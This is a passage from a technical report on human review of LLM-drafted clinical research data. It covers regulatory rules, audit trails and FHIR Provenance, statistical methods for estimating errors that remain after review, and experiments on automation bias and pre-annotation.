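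A US government database still listed the FDA guidance as a draft in July 2026. That month, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that high-level departures had made the pace of the agency's AI plans uncertain. Under a presidential order, the FDA has also begun to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so a search for a final version may need both terms.

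Other guidance has been published or is in preparation, but none of it yet adds a binding duty. Jones Day's *EMA And FDA Align On Good AI Practice In Drug Development* (2026) describes joint principles that the two agencies published in January 2026. The principles are voluntary and include clear context of use, data governance and management throughout a system's life. According to notes from a February 2026 meeting between the EMA and industry, guidance on AI in clinical development is in preparation, and a concept paper will come before a full draft.

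In *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations*, Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz (2026) found little guidance for hospitals that run trials on which documents to keep, or on how an inspector could later reconstruct a decision that AI had influenced. Hospitals therefore have to work out many of the details themselves. Wójcik and colleagues argue that a hospital should assess the whole workflow, including the people who check the output, and not just the model. They offer a framework for this, but nobody has validated it yet.

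The table applies the three established texts to five kinds of project.

| Project | Part 11 | E6(R3) | EMA guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug trial for approval in the US and EU | yes | yes | yes |
| Academic drug trial in the EU, not for submission | usually no | its principles may apply, depending on local rules | yes |
| Chart study submitted to the FDA to support a drug | yes | usually no | no |
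| Academic chart study for a journal | usually no | no | no |
| Systematic review for a journal | usually no | no | no |

The rules also apply to trials run by universities. The Danish Medicines Agency's *Common deviations related to data-handling, etc. in investigator-initiated trials* refers researchers who run their own trials to the EMA guideline for further information.

In the last two kinds of project, a team could overwrite 31 with 18 in a spreadsheet and keep no record of the change without breaking any rule in the three texts in the table. Privacy law, ethics committees and journals may still impose other duties, and evidence-synthesis bodies have their own standards. Researchers can also adopt machine drafts most easily in these projects.

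### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and override or disregard it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the Act's term for the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The article doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, and awareness of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it.

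Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, which probably don't include most of the software described here. The Act counts a system as high-risk if it has a listed use, such as screening job applicants, or is part of certain regulated products, including many medical devices. Filling in a research table isn't a listed use. A tool that also guides patients' treatment could qualify as a medical device, and its maker would need to check whether it counts as high-risk.

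The Act also exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A university's own extraction model, built and used only for research, could fall under this exemption. A commercial chatbot with many uses doesn't qualify just because a researcher pastes a pathology report into it.

The duties don't apply yet, even for high-risk systems. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had moved their start date to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

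### Keeping the history when data move

An audit trail usually stays in the software that created it. If a hospital sends tumour sizes to a registry as a plain spreadsheet, the registry might receive a corrected value of 18 with no sign that a machine first extracted 31. FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a widely used standard for exchanging health data, has a record type called Provenance for sharing this history.

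A Provenance record links a piece of data to who or what acted on it, when, and from which source. In the running example, the agent in the first record would be the extraction software, and the source would be the pathology report. FHIR's suggested roles for agents include "assembler", for a device that extracts existing information to create something new. A second record would list reviewer A as the author of the revised value, and a third would list reviewer B as its "verifier". Each record can point to a specific version of the tumour size, so the verification of 18 doesn't carry over if a rerun later changes the value.

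This is easiest if each field is a separate FHIR record, because Provenance normally describes a whole record. The entry for the software can include its version number, but the basic standard has no dedicated place for a prompt version. A team would have to save the prompt as a document and link to it, or add a custom field. The receiving system also has to keep the Provenance records, or the 18 that two people checked will look the same as an unchecked value.

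### What a log can't show

An audit trail can prove that someone using reviewer B's account confirmed the value 18 at 10:20, but not that reviewer B read the pathology report. Signatures have the same limitation, because a person can sign records without reading them, even one at a time. Part 11 lets a person who signs many records in one session enter full credentials for the first and only one component, such as a password, for the rest. EMA warns that signing records in batches undermines a thorough review, and that one signature just before the database locks will rarely be enough.

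The time spent on each record can reveal some of the most cursory reviews. The longest reports in the EndoExtract study ran to 2,000 words, which take about eight minutes to read at 250 words a minute. A reviewer who signs off all the fields from such a report in 40 seconds can't have read it in full, though she may have properly checked a few highlighted passages, which may be all the project asked of her. Long times are harder to interpret, because she may have been reading carefully or been interrupted. Recording whether she opened the source document helps a little, since an unopened document is good evidence that she didn't check it.

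Edit rates can mislead even when the log is complete. In the better draft described earlier, the reviewer corrected eight errors and changed about ten correct values to wrong ones, so the log would show about 18 edits in 1,000 values, or 1.8%. A manager who knew from a pilot that about 2% of the draft was wrong might conclude that the reviewer had caught nearly every error, when she had missed 12 of the 20.

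Managers can learn from comparing reviewers' edit rates if the software assigns records to reviewers at random. If one reviewer edits 7% of values and another edits 2%, the difference probably comes from the reviewers rather than the records. Either the first is changing correct values or the second is missing errors, and someone has to reopen a sample of the source documents to find out which.

Regulators may increasingly want evidence that review was more than a formality. Mondaq's *FDA Moves On Two Fronts* (2026), a legal commentary, describes a warning letter the FDA sent in April 2026 to a drug manufacturer that had used AI to write product specifications and manufacturing procedures. When inspectors found gaps, company representatives reportedly said the AI hadn't told them about the relevant requirements. The case concerned manufacturing, not research data, but the commentary advises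 companies to keep audit trails showing that reviewers find and fix gaps in AI output.

Edits are reasonable evidence of careful review when a draft has many errors. When a draft is nearly perfect, a careful reviewer may have nothing to fix, and her log will look the same as that of someone who accepted every value without checking it. If she knows that her employer treats edits as proof of care, she has a reason to make some, but since almost every value is already right, her changes would probably introduce errors.

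## Measuring the errors that remain after review

A log of edits doesn't show which errors a reviewer missed. To estimate how many remain, a team has to recheck the data against the source documents or test the reviewer on data with known errors.

### Agreement and accuracy

Suppose a reviewer accepts all 1,000 values in the weaker draft described earlier, 80 of which are wrong. Her table matches the draft completely and is 92% accurate. The reviewer in the original example corrected 60 errors and made about nine correct values wrong. His table matches the draft on only 93% of fields but is 97% accurate. A manager who ranked the two reviewers by agreement with the machine would therefore rank the less accurate one first.

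Agreement between two tables can also understate their accuracy. In the six systematic reviews, the two teams' finished tables agreed on only 77.2% of elements, though each was about 90% accurate. When two tables have errors in different places, each error adds a disagreement, so the tables disagree more often than either one is wrong. In their review of older papers, Garza and colleagues warn that measures of agreement can differ substantially from measures of accuracy.

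### Measures for a single field

Field-level accuracy is the share of values that match the reference standard. It can hide poor performance on uncommon findings. For example, if 20 of 200 patients have lymphovascular invasion according to the reference standard, a reviewed table that records it as absent in all 200 is 90% accurate but misses all 20 cases. Researchers therefore usually report other measures alongside accuracy.

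| | Reference standard: present | Reference standard: not present |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed table: present | 12 | 4 |
| Reviewed table: not present | 8 | 176 |

| Measure | Definition | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all values that are right | 188 / 200 | 94% |
| Sensitivity, or recall | share of patients with the feature whom the table records as having it | 12 / 20 | 60% |
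| Specificity | share of patients without the feature whom the table records as not having it | 176 / 180 | 98% |
| Positive predictive value, or precision | share of "present" entries that are right | 12 / 16 | 75% |
| Cohen's kappa | agreement beyond what chance would produce | (0.94 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836) | 0.63 |

The 0.836 in the kappa calculation is the agreement expected by chance. The table has 8% of patients marked "present", and the reference standard has 10%. Two people assigning labels at random in those proportions would agree on 0.08 × 0.10 + 0.92 × 0.90, or 83.6%, of patients. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

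If 10% of patients have a condition, a table that records "not present" for everyone would be 90% accurate, but its sensitivity and its kappa against the correct values would both be zero. Kappa measures agreement, so its usefulness depends on what is being compared. A reviewer who accepts every entry in the machine draft will have a kappa of 1 with that draft, even if the draft contains errors.

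Positive predictive value depends on how common the feature is. If half of the 200 patients had lymphovascular invasion, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of 96% instead of 75%. Sensitivity and specificity don't depend on prevalence in this way, which is why Garza and colleagues prefer them to an overall error rate.

In Gartlehner's preliminary results for two systematic reviews, the verified machine drafts had a precision of 99.4% and a recall of 86.4%. This suggests that the errors left after verification were mostly missing values.

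Error rates also depend on which fields a team counts. In *Comparing Medical Record Abstraction (MRA) Error Rates in an Observational Study*, Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023) reanalyzed an audit of the charts of newborns with opioid withdrawal. They calculated an error rate for each hospital and pooled the results, which gave 1.04% of all fields, or 2.57% of fields that contained a value. The earlier paper on the same audit reported rates of about 1.2% and 3.0%.

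### The reference standard contains errors too

These accuracy measures are valid only if the reference standard is right. In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, 7.5% of the values in the routinely entered test data were wrong. If a team used those data as its standard, a perfect table would score 92.5%.

A reference standard made by correcting a machine draft keeps every error the reviewer missed. In the weaker draft, 20 of the machine's errors remained after review. If the reviewed table becomes the standard, those 20 values count as correct. A better model that gets them right is then marked wrong on all 20, while the reviewed table scores 100%.

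Studies of text labelling outside medicine have found that a model scores higher when it is judged against labels from people who saw its suggestions. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), labels matched a model's 43.9% of the time when the annotators worked alone and 71.5% when they saw its suggestions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that model scores were also inflated when the standard was a majority vote of five people who had each seen the model's suggestions. That study used subjective labels, for which several answers may be defensible, so the effect could be smaller for a measurement such as tumour size. Some of the increase in scores could also be genuine, if the suggestions helped people notice things they would have missed.

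It's safer to have experts fill in an empty form without seeing the machine's draft. A team that can't do this for the whole dataset can do it for a random sample.

Many studies compare the machine's values with human values and recheck only the differences. Suppose that in 1,000 fields, the machine alone is wrong in 60, the person alone is wrong in 40, and both have the same wrong value in 20. Rechecking the 100 differences finds 60 machine errors but misses the 20 shared ones, so the machine's accuracy is calculated as 94% when it is actually 92%.

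Researchers who evaluate diagnostic tests call this practice discrepant resolution. FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* includes a worked example of its problems. According to *IVD Study Designs Warrant Consultation With CDRH Staff*, a trade press report on the draft guidance in The Gray Sheet, the agency considered discrepant resolution alone inadequate when the standard is imperfect.

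A team can fix much of this by also rechecking a random sample of the fields that agree. In the example, a sample of 300 of the 900 matching fields would contain about seven shared errors, which scales up to about 20 in all 900.

### Grading errors in head and neck cancer records

Koevorden and colleagues had two physicians and an open-source LLM extract 29 categories of information from 1,482 pages of head and neck cancer consultation records for 60 patients. Six clinical experts then evaluated 2,555 extracted values. They first judged, while blinded, whether each LLM value matched the physicians' consensus. They then classified every mismatch as incorrect, incomplete, missing, invented, or containing excess information, and rated its impact on a five-point scale.

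The model's accuracy ranged from 74% for pathology to 90% for patient characteristics. The experts rated 68 errors (2.7% of the values) as high-impact, but their ratings varied widely. About four values (0.16%) were invented, and these had little impact.

A single accuracy figure would treat a missing detail and a wrong diagnosis as the same, so it is useful to record the type of error separately from whether the data match. But the experts classified only the mismatches, so the count again left out errors that appeared in both the model's output and the physicians' consensus.

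The two physicians disagreed on 29% of values before reaching a consensus. If one of them was wrong each time, their average error rate was at least 14.5%, though some disagreements may have come from vague categories or different levels of detail. The study graded the model's values before any human correction, so it measured errors in the draft rather than the errors left after review.

### Random audits

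Suppose a team draws 300 fields at random from its finished table, an expert extracts them again from the source documents, and every value matches. The true error rate could still be above zero. If it were 1%, the chance of drawing 300 correct values would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The team can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. When an audit finds no errors, this upper limit is approximately three divided by the number of fields checked.

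The calculation assumes that errors occur independently, but one badly formatted report can cause dozens. Suppose the team saved time by taking 20 fields from each of 15 reports. Statisticians describe the clustering with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if errors in the same report are unrelated and 1 if all of a report's fields are right or wrong together. With *m* fields per report, the sample is worth less by a factor of

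1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

If ρ is 0.05, the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. The 300 fields then provide about as much information as 154 independent fields, and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 1.9%.

A sample of 15 reports may also miss a rare but severe extraction failure. If extraction goes badly wrong on one report in 50, there is a 74% chance that none of the 15 is affected. Sampling one field from each of 300 reports would almost certainly include at least one affected report, but the auditor would have to open 20 times as many documents.

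The auditor can miss errors too. Garza and colleagues cite error rates of 16.4% to 30.0% for human inspection in other disciplines. Extracting each value again, as in this example, is safer than verifying the existing one, though the auditor and the reviewer may still misunderstand the field in the same way.

Published audits are often less rigorous. For *Predicting Pediatric Urological Surgery Duration Through Multimodal Patient-Physician Feature Fusion*, one medical informatics engineer compared a model's output with the patient records for 500 randomly selected cases. Average scores for four fields ranged from 93.43% to 99.6%. The sample was large, but incomplete values received partial credit, so an average of 99% could mean that one value in 100 was completely wrong or that many lacked a small detail.

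*Integrating Large Language Models with Deep Learning for Breast Cancer Treatment* compared a subset of extractions with the original pathology reports and excluded the few cases with errors from the analysis. Similar errors probably remain among the patients whose data nobody checked. If complicated reports cause more errors, the exclusions could also bias the sample toward patients with simpler disease.

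### Planted errors

A team can measure a reviewer's detection rate by planting errors in the draft. Suppose it changes 50 correct values to wrong ones, keeps a list, and sends the draft for review as usual. If the reviewer corrects 38 of them, her estimated detection rate is 76%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 86%.

The share of planted errors that the reviewer caught, 76%, can also be used to estimate how many genuine errors remain. If she corrected 60 genuine errors during the same review, the draft probably contained about 60 / 0.76 = 79, so about 19 remain. The ends of the confidence interval for that share give about 10 and 36, so a test with 50 planted errors provides only a rough estimate.

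Planting errors to test a reviewer works only if they are as hard to notice as genuine ones. Replacing the invasive tumour size with the total extent of disease is a fair test because models make that mistake. An entry of 180 mm for an 18 mm tumour is easier to spot and would make the reviewer seem more accurate than she is. An audit trail from earlier reviews is a good source of realistic errors, but it contains only those that somebody noticed.

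Planting too many errors can also distort the result by making the reviewer more alert. Fifty planted errors would more than triple the number in a draft with 20 genuine ones. Spreading the planted errors over several months helps. Before locking the dataset, the team must restore the original value wherever it planted an error, including where the reviewer changed the error to another wrong value.

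Planted errors don't measure false corrections, in which a reviewer changes a correct value to a wrong one. To find those, another person can check each edit in the audit trail against the source, skipping edits to planted errors. In the weaker draft, that means rechecking about 69 values instead of 1,000.

In a study reported by Targeted Oncology (2026), researchers planted errors in simulated oncology records. Cancer specialists found an average of 47.8% of the errors in complex discharge summaries. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 97.8%, while Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model that can run locally, found 35.6%. The errors, such as an incorrect chemotherapy regimen, were in the source documents, so the results don't measure how many errors people find when they compare a table of extracted data with its source.

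### Estimating errors from two reviewers

Two people can review the same draft without seeing each other's corrections. Suppose reviewer A finds 40 errors, reviewer B finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. Together they find 46 different errors.

Reviewer B found 24 of reviewer A's 40 errors, or 60%. If she also found 60% of all the errors in the draft, her 30 imply a total of 50:

40 × 30 / 24 = 50

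An estimated four errors remain. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch.

The calculation assumes that reviewer B is no more likely to find an error if reviewer A has found it. In practice, both will probably notice a number from the wrong column and miss a value that matches a highlighted but misleading passage. If the draft also contained 30 plausible errors that neither reviewer could detect, their lists would not change, so the estimate would still be 50. The true total would be 80, and 34 errors would remain instead of the estimated four.

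False corrections can make the estimate too high. If each reviewer lists five that the other does not, the calculation becomes 45 × 35 / 24, or about 66. The estimate can also be too high if one reviewer is good at finding clinical errors and the other at finding numerical ones, because their lists then overlap less than chance would predict. An adjudicator should check the corrections before the team calculates the estimate, and the team should treat a low estimate as a minimum.

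### How many errors are acceptable

The Society for Clinical Data Management (SCDM), a professional body, publishes the best-known guidance on acceptable error rates. Its chapter *Measuring Data Quality*, republished in December 2023 but last revised in 2008, acknowledges that there is no industry-wide standard. It lists popular limits instead:

| Fields | Errors per 10,000 fields | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
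| All fields | 50 | 0.5% |
| Critical fields | 0 to 10 | 0% to 0.1% |
| Noncritical fields | 20 to 100 | 0.2% to 1% |

A limit on the overall error rate doesn't limit errors in the critical fields, which are the main measures of a treatment's safety and effectiveness. In a study with 500 patients and 200 fields for each, the popular limit of 0.5% allows 500 errors among the 100,000 fields. If all 500 were in the field for tumour response, that outcome would be wrong for every patient and the dataset would still pass.

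A sample is also a poor way to demonstrate a very low error rate. By the rule of three, showing that a field's error rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 values with no errors, and this study has only 500 patients. The *Measuring Data Quality* chapter recommends checking all the key safety and efficacy variables. For other fields, it mentions two common sample sizes, 10% of patients or the square root of the number of patients plus one. In a study of 400 patients, those rules give 40 and 21 records, but neither number depends on how low an error rate the team needs to show.

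These limits apply to differences between a completed data form and the database, which are mostly typing and processing errors. Error rates for chart abstraction are much higher. The 6.57% average from older papers is 13 times the overall limit, and even the lowest figure from the newborn charts, 1.04%, is twice the limit. A team that claims to meet "the 0.5% standard" should therefore state whether it compared the database with a form or with the patient's record.

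SCDM's approach is changing. On the web page for its handbook, the *GCDMP*, the society separates recent chapters from "legacy" ones that offer insight into the profession's history. *Measuring Data Quality* is almost certainly a legacy chapter. In late 2025, the society circulated a draft of a new chapter, *Risk-based Clinical Data Management*, for review. In it, Nadolny, Celingant and colleagues (2025) advise teams to concentrate on errors that could affect participants' safety or the reliability of the results. They recommend sampling to test whether quality meets targets set in advance, and looking for systematic causes if it doesn't.

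Under the draft, teams would judge each risk by how likely it is, how much harm it could do and how easily someone would detect it, with no new universal limit. By those criteria, a wrong tumour size that matches a phrase in the report deserves more attention than one outside the permitted range.

Few chart studies report whether they met any target. Garza and colleagues cite a review in which only three articles (8.3%) reported measuring and controlling the error rate of chart abstraction. They argue that readers should expect an accuracy measure just as they expect confidence intervals.

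### How errors change a study's result

How an error affects a study depends partly on whether it is equally likely in each treatment group. Suppose a study compares cancer recurrence in 1,000 patients on a new treatment and 1,000 on the standard one.

| | Recurrences, new treatment | Recurrences, standard treatment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment works, no extraction errors | 200 | 300 | 100 fewer |
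| Treatment works, 10% of values wrong at random in both groups | 260 | 340 | 80 fewer |
| Treatment has no effect, no extraction errors | 300 | 300 | none |
| Treatment has no effect, 20% of recurrences missed in the new-treatment group only | 240 | 300 | 60 fewer |

When errors are random, the records of 20 of the 200 patients who had a recurrence on the new treatment omit it, and the records of 80 of the 800 who had none wrongly show one. The same kinds of error occur in the other group, so the measured difference between the groups shrinks. The study would need about 75% more patients to have the same chance of detecting the benefit. Garza and colleagues conclude that error rates in the published literature could require samples at least 20% larger. Random errors usually weaken an association like this, though by chance they can strengthen it in a particular study.

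In the last row, the errors create a benefit that doesn't exist. A difference of 60 between groups this large would easily be statistically significant by conventional standards. Yet only 60 of the 2,000 values are wrong, or 3%, compared with 10% in the example with random errors, so an overall error rate would make the more misleading dataset look better.

The errors that remain after review could differ between treatment groups if patients on the new treatment had their follow-up scans at another hospital and the software didn't select those reports. They could also differ if reviewers knew which treatment each patient received and checked unexpected recurrences more carefully in one group. A team can hide the treatment from reviewers where possible and audit each group separately.

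Errors in dates can do similar damage. Flatiron Health's *Can You Trust Real-World Data Extracted by a Large Language Model (LLM)?* points out that a date only a few days off can put events in the wrong order. If a scan showing cancer growth is wrongly dated before the treatment being studied, an analyst may exclude the patient or attribute the growth to an earlier drug. Flatiron supplies research data from cancer patients' records, so it has a commercial interest in showing that its extraction works.

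Researchers can also run the final analysis separately on human-extracted and machine-extracted data and compare the results. *More Personalized Medicine Possible Using Large Language Models* (Borfitz, 2025) describes one such comparison, presented by Flatiron's head of oncology research. Across 14 cancer types, data from a Claude-based model and data from expert abstractors gave nearly the same progression-free survival (the time patients live without their cancer getting worse).

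That is useful evidence because it tests the result researchers want to measure. But similar survival across all patients could hide errors that cancel out, such as progression dates that are too early for one treatment and too late for another. If the abstractors and the model both missed progression more often in one treatment group, their results would match but both would be biased.

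## Evidence of over-trust in chart abstraction and annotation

An audit can show that a reviewer missed 20 errors in a machine draft, but not whether the draft caused her to miss them. To find out, researchers have to compare people who see the draft with people who don't, on the fields where the draft is wrong.

### A test for over-trust

Suppose software drafts 1,000 fields from a set of pathology reports and gets 100 of them wrong. Researchers randomly assign similar reviewers either to correct the draft or to fill in an empty form from the same reports, then score both groups against a reference standard.

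| | Fields where the draft is wrong (100) | Fields where the draft is right (900) | All fields (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong after assisted review | 60 | 18 | 78 |
| Wrong after unaided extraction | 20 | 90 | 110 |
| Effect of the draft | 40 more errors | 72 fewer errors | 32 fewer errors |

On the 100 fields where the draft is wrong, assisted reviewers leave 60 errors and unaided reviewers make 20, so the draft adds a net 40 errors. If a wrong value sometimes prevented an error by sending a reviewer to the right part of the report, the draft caused more than 40.

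Assisted and unaided reviewers have to be compared on the same fields. In this example, unaided reviewers get 11% of all fields wrong but 20% of the fields that the machine got wrong, because passages that are difficult for the machine tend to be difficult for people too. Comparing the assisted reviewers' 60% error rate on the fields the machine got wrong with the unaided reviewers' overall 11% would exaggerate the harm.

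The draft still improves accuracy across all fields here, from 89.0% without it to 92.2% with it. But if a study reported only those two numbers, its readers would not know that reviewers had accepted 40 wrong values they would have got right without the draft.

A high acceptance rate is not evidence of over-trust. Suppose a draft contains 1,000 values, 100 of them wrong. A reviewer who corrects only the 100 wrong values accepts 90% of the draft, and so does a reviewer who accepts all the wrong values and changes 100 correct ones to wrong ones. Even if a team knows that its reviewers accept 60% of the wrong values, it can't attribute those errors to the draft without knowing how often people working without a draft get the same fields wrong. If they also get 60% wrong, the draft made no difference to the error rate on those fields.

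### A randomised trial of prescreening

The closest approach to this test in chart abstraction is a prescreening trial led by Ravi Parikh, a cancer doctor at Emory University, and colleagues. *Nature Communications* published the trial in 2026, but this account relies instead on a press release from Parikh's institute, Winship Cancer Institute, titled *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials*, and on his LinkedIn post, *How Human-AI Teams Can Transform Clinical Trial Eligibility*.

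The researchers ran a randomised comparison in which research staff searched hundreds of real patient records for the details that determine whether a patient might qualify for a cancer trial. Staff worked either unaided or with software from the company Mendel.ai. The researchers also scored the software on its own.

Staff reviewing charts were 76% accurate with the AI and 71% without it. On biomarkers, the molecular features of a tumour that many trials require, accuracy was 91% with the AI and 81% without. The AI also improved accuracy on cancer stage but reduced it on performance status, a score for how well a patient manages everyday activities. Review took about 37 minutes per chart either way.

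Parikh reports that staff using the AI did worse than unaided staff in areas where the AI was badly wrong, which is the pattern the test is meant to detect. He attributes this to automation bias. His post doesn't give the accuracy figures for performance status, so the size of the effect is unclear, and it doesn't separate the patients whose status the AI got wrong from those it got right. Another possible explanation is that staff spent so much of their 37 minutes checking the AI's other answers that they read less of the chart.

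The software was less accurate than people working alone, but people using it were more accurate than either, so they evidently rejected many of its errors. Parikh suggests that staff used the time they saved on searching to check the AI's work, and that this may have limited over-reliance. This is plausible, but confirming it would take an experiment that varied how much time people had for checking.

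In 2024, Abigail Beaney reported interim results from the same trial in Clinical Trials Arena, a trade site. Among 74 patients, accuracy was 78.7% for nurses with the AI, 76.7% for nurses without it and 63.5% for the AI alone. The median review took 34.1 minutes with the AI and 43.9 without it. In an interview published with the results, Mendel.ai's chief executive, Karim Galil, said the nurses were significantly faster with the software. By the final analysis, the saving of almost ten minutes had disappeared, but the gain in accuracy had grown from two percentage points to five.

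Mendel.ai funded the trial. Winship Cancer Institute states that the company had no role in the study's design, data collection, analysis or interpretation, but Beaney described Mendel.ai as having conducted the trial with the University of Pennsylvania. These accounts are hard to reconcile, and the result would be more convincing if a group without funding from the company repeated it. Still, commercial interest would not explain a finding that the product made staff worse at one task and saved no time.

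### When reviewers reject right values

Parikh's team also found what could be called under-trust. In areas where the AI was right but staff were sceptical of it, staff with the AI were less accurate than the AI alone. Parikh calls this confirmation bias, meaning that people held on to their own reading when the software contradicted it.

Suppose the AI gets a biomarker right for 95 out of 100 patients, while staff get it right for 80 unaided and 88 with the AI. The AI has raised their accuracy by eight points, but they would have gained another seven by accepting every value it proposed. They couldn't have known that in advance, and accepting every value would also have meant accepting the AI's errors on performance status.

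Under-trust leads reviewers to make false corrections, changing correct values to wrong ones, but a false correction doesn't always make the data worse than they would have been without the machine. If a registrar changes a correct "positive" to "equivocal" but would also have entered "equivocal" on an empty form, the machine's draft made the data neither better nor worse.

### Language-model drafts of drug side effects

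The most detailed recent experiment with LLM drafts also concerns patient records. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, studied side effects of immune checkpoint inhibitors, cancer drugs that can cause the immune system to attack healthy organs. Their software, built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, searched clinic notes for six conditions, such as inflammation of the lungs or heart. For each condition, it proposed a severity grade, whether the clinician attributed the condition to the drug, and how certain the clinician was.

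Seventeen research staff (16 coordinators and a nurse) at a Boston cancer centre each reviewed 20 notes after an hour of training. They reviewed ten with the machine's labels already filled in and the supporting phrases highlighted, and ten by hand. The researchers randomised which set of notes each person reviewed with assistance and which method came first.

| | By hand | With the machine draft |
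|---|---|---|
| Median time per note | 428 seconds | 242 seconds |
| Notes with all six current grades right | 19.4% | 25.9% |
| Severity grades right | 80.0% | 84.3% |
| Attributions right | 86.4% | 92.8% |
| Agreement on current grades, first set of notes | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| Agreement on current grades, second set of notes | 0.51 | 0.82 |

The agreement figures are Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read in the same way as kappa.

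With the draft, staff saved 43.5% of their time and were somewhat more accurate. The improvement in attribution is fairly secure, but the improvement in severity grades is not. Of the 16 people whose results the researchers could compare, eight graded more accurately with the draft, six less accurately and two equally well, which is close to what chance would produce.

Agreement rose far more than accuracy. With the draft, staff mostly gave the same current grades, but about 19% of those grades were wrong, so many of the remaining errors were probably the same error made by several people. The draft is the most likely source, though some notes may have misled everyone, and the reference standard may have been wrong in places. The rise in agreement to 0.85 would have falsely reassured a team that used agreement between two reviewers as its quality check.

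Gallifant and colleagues think that the model's suggestions probably pulled staff's judgement towards them, an effect known as anchoring. They count the added consistency as a benefit for safety monitoring but warn that anchoring could also make reviewers complacent. Their study wasn't designed to distinguish the two. In an earlier trial run of the software, two coordinators who used it on 299 notes agreed with the model (a kappa of 0.89) more than they agreed with each other (0.80). They may have relied too heavily on the model's suggestions, or they may have correctly accepted suggestions that were usually right.

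The researchers already have most of what the test for over-trust requires, including a reference standard, the model's labels, and unaided grades from other staff for the same notes. They could check whether assisted staff did worse than unaided staff where the model was wrong. But 20 notes with six conditions each give only 120 current grades, so there would be few model errors to examine.

Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply. Staff who worked by hand used a spreadsheet, while those with the draft had a purpose-built screen with highlighting and keyboard shortcuts, so some of the time saved may have come from the screen. The notes also came from an older collection on which the software performed well. When the researchers ran it silently on 884 new notes over three months, it performed worse, and its grades matched human review for only 62% of notes. Staff using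 it in practice would see more wrong drafts, so any over-trust would let more errors through.

### Pre-annotation before language models

Researchers worried about this kind of influence long before LLMs. They built and tested older text-reading software on documents in which people had marked every diagnosis, drug or name. To speed up the marking, some researchers had a program label the text first and asked annotators to correct the labels, a method called pre-annotation. The task resembles verification, except that annotators mark phrases in a text instead of filling in a table.

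*Evaluating the impact of pre-annotation on annotation speed and potential bias* (Lingren, Deleger and colleagues, 2013), one of the better-known experiments, found that pre-annotating clinical trial announcements saved between 13.85% and 21.5% of the time per labelled item. It found no significant bias, and agreement between annotators ranged from 93.4% to 95.5%. The group's earlier conference abstract, *Pre-annotating Clinical Notes and Clinical Trial Announcements for Gold Standard Corpus Development* (2012), also covered 1,655 clinical notes and reported a wider range of savings, from 2.89% to 29.1%.

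*The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification* later found a similar result with pathology reports. Two annotators marked names, dates and other identifying details in 2,100 reports so that software could learn to remove them. Pre-annotation made the annotators faster with little difference in quality. The paper cautions that a poorer pre-annotation tool could have lowered quality, and the team had first spent time adapting theirs to Australian records.

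These results are reassuring about overall quality, but annotators may still over-trust the minority of labels that the program gets wrong. The design of another experiment shows why this over-trust is easy to miss. In *Evaluating the effects of machine pre-annotation and an interactive annotation interface* (2014), South, Mowery and colleagues had seven annotators mark identifying details in 1,535 clinical documents. Each annotator received seven batches with machine help and eight without, randomly assigned. The help consisted of labels from a program trained on a different kind of record, plus a tool that searched for repeats of anything the annotator had just marked.

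This was a realistic test, since a program makes many mistakes on unfamiliar documents. But the planned analysis compared average scores with and without the program's help for each type of detail. An average combines cases where the program was right with cases where it was wrong, as the overall accuracy does in the invented example. South and colleagues also built their reference standard by settling differences among the annotators' labels, including those made with help, so it could contain some of the program's errors.

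Practice can also distort these comparisons, because people get faster and more consistent as they go. *Using Nonexperts for Annotating Pharmacokinetic Drug-Drug Interaction Mentions in Product Labeling* dealt with this by having each participant work without help, then with two levels of pre-annotation, then without help again. If people do better in the last round than in the first, some of the apparent benefit of pre-annotation is due to practice.

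Some teams have seen pre-annotation cause problems, and others have avoided it because they expected problems. Annotators labelled *SemClinBr*, a collection of clinical notes in Portuguese, with an assistant that suggested labels partly on the basis of terms people had already marked. The assistant saved considerable time, but the team's error analysis showed that it also helped spread inconsistencies through the collection. An annotator's early mistake could come back as a suggestion, and accepting it would reinforce the mistake. The same could happen in a chart study if a team added reviewers' corrections to the prompt as examples without checking them.

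The annotators for *A dataset of 200 structured product labels annotated for adverse drug reactions* worked without machine suggestions, although their software could have displayed them. The team feared that people would miss reactions the machine had left unmarked, and that too many false suggestions would slow them down. The first fear is about a kind of over-trust that experiments on wrong values can overlook, in which people don't look for what the machine didn't show. The team's choice isn't evidence that over-trust would have occurred.

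### Explicit facts and matters of judgement

A recent experiment found that giving pathologists an LLM's draft to edit had almost no effect on agreement. Chow and colleagues had two pathologists edit the model's draft for all 893 reports to build the reference standard for their pathology registry. The same pathologists also annotated 196 of the reports without the draft. Kappa differed by 0.015 on average between the two conditions, and the median difference was zero. Of the 93 comparable combinations of annotator, organ and field, 14 had higher agreement with the draft, 7 had lower agreement and 72 had the same.

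Chow and colleagues conclude that the draft did not systematically anchor the pathologists. That may be right, but kappa is an insensitive measure of anchoring. The model matched the final reference standard on about 92% of values. If the pathologists had accepted a quarter of the model's errors because they trusted the draft, this would have affected only about 2% of values, and if both accepted the same wrong value, they would still agree. The reference standard came from the edited drafts, so the 92% may be slightly too high.

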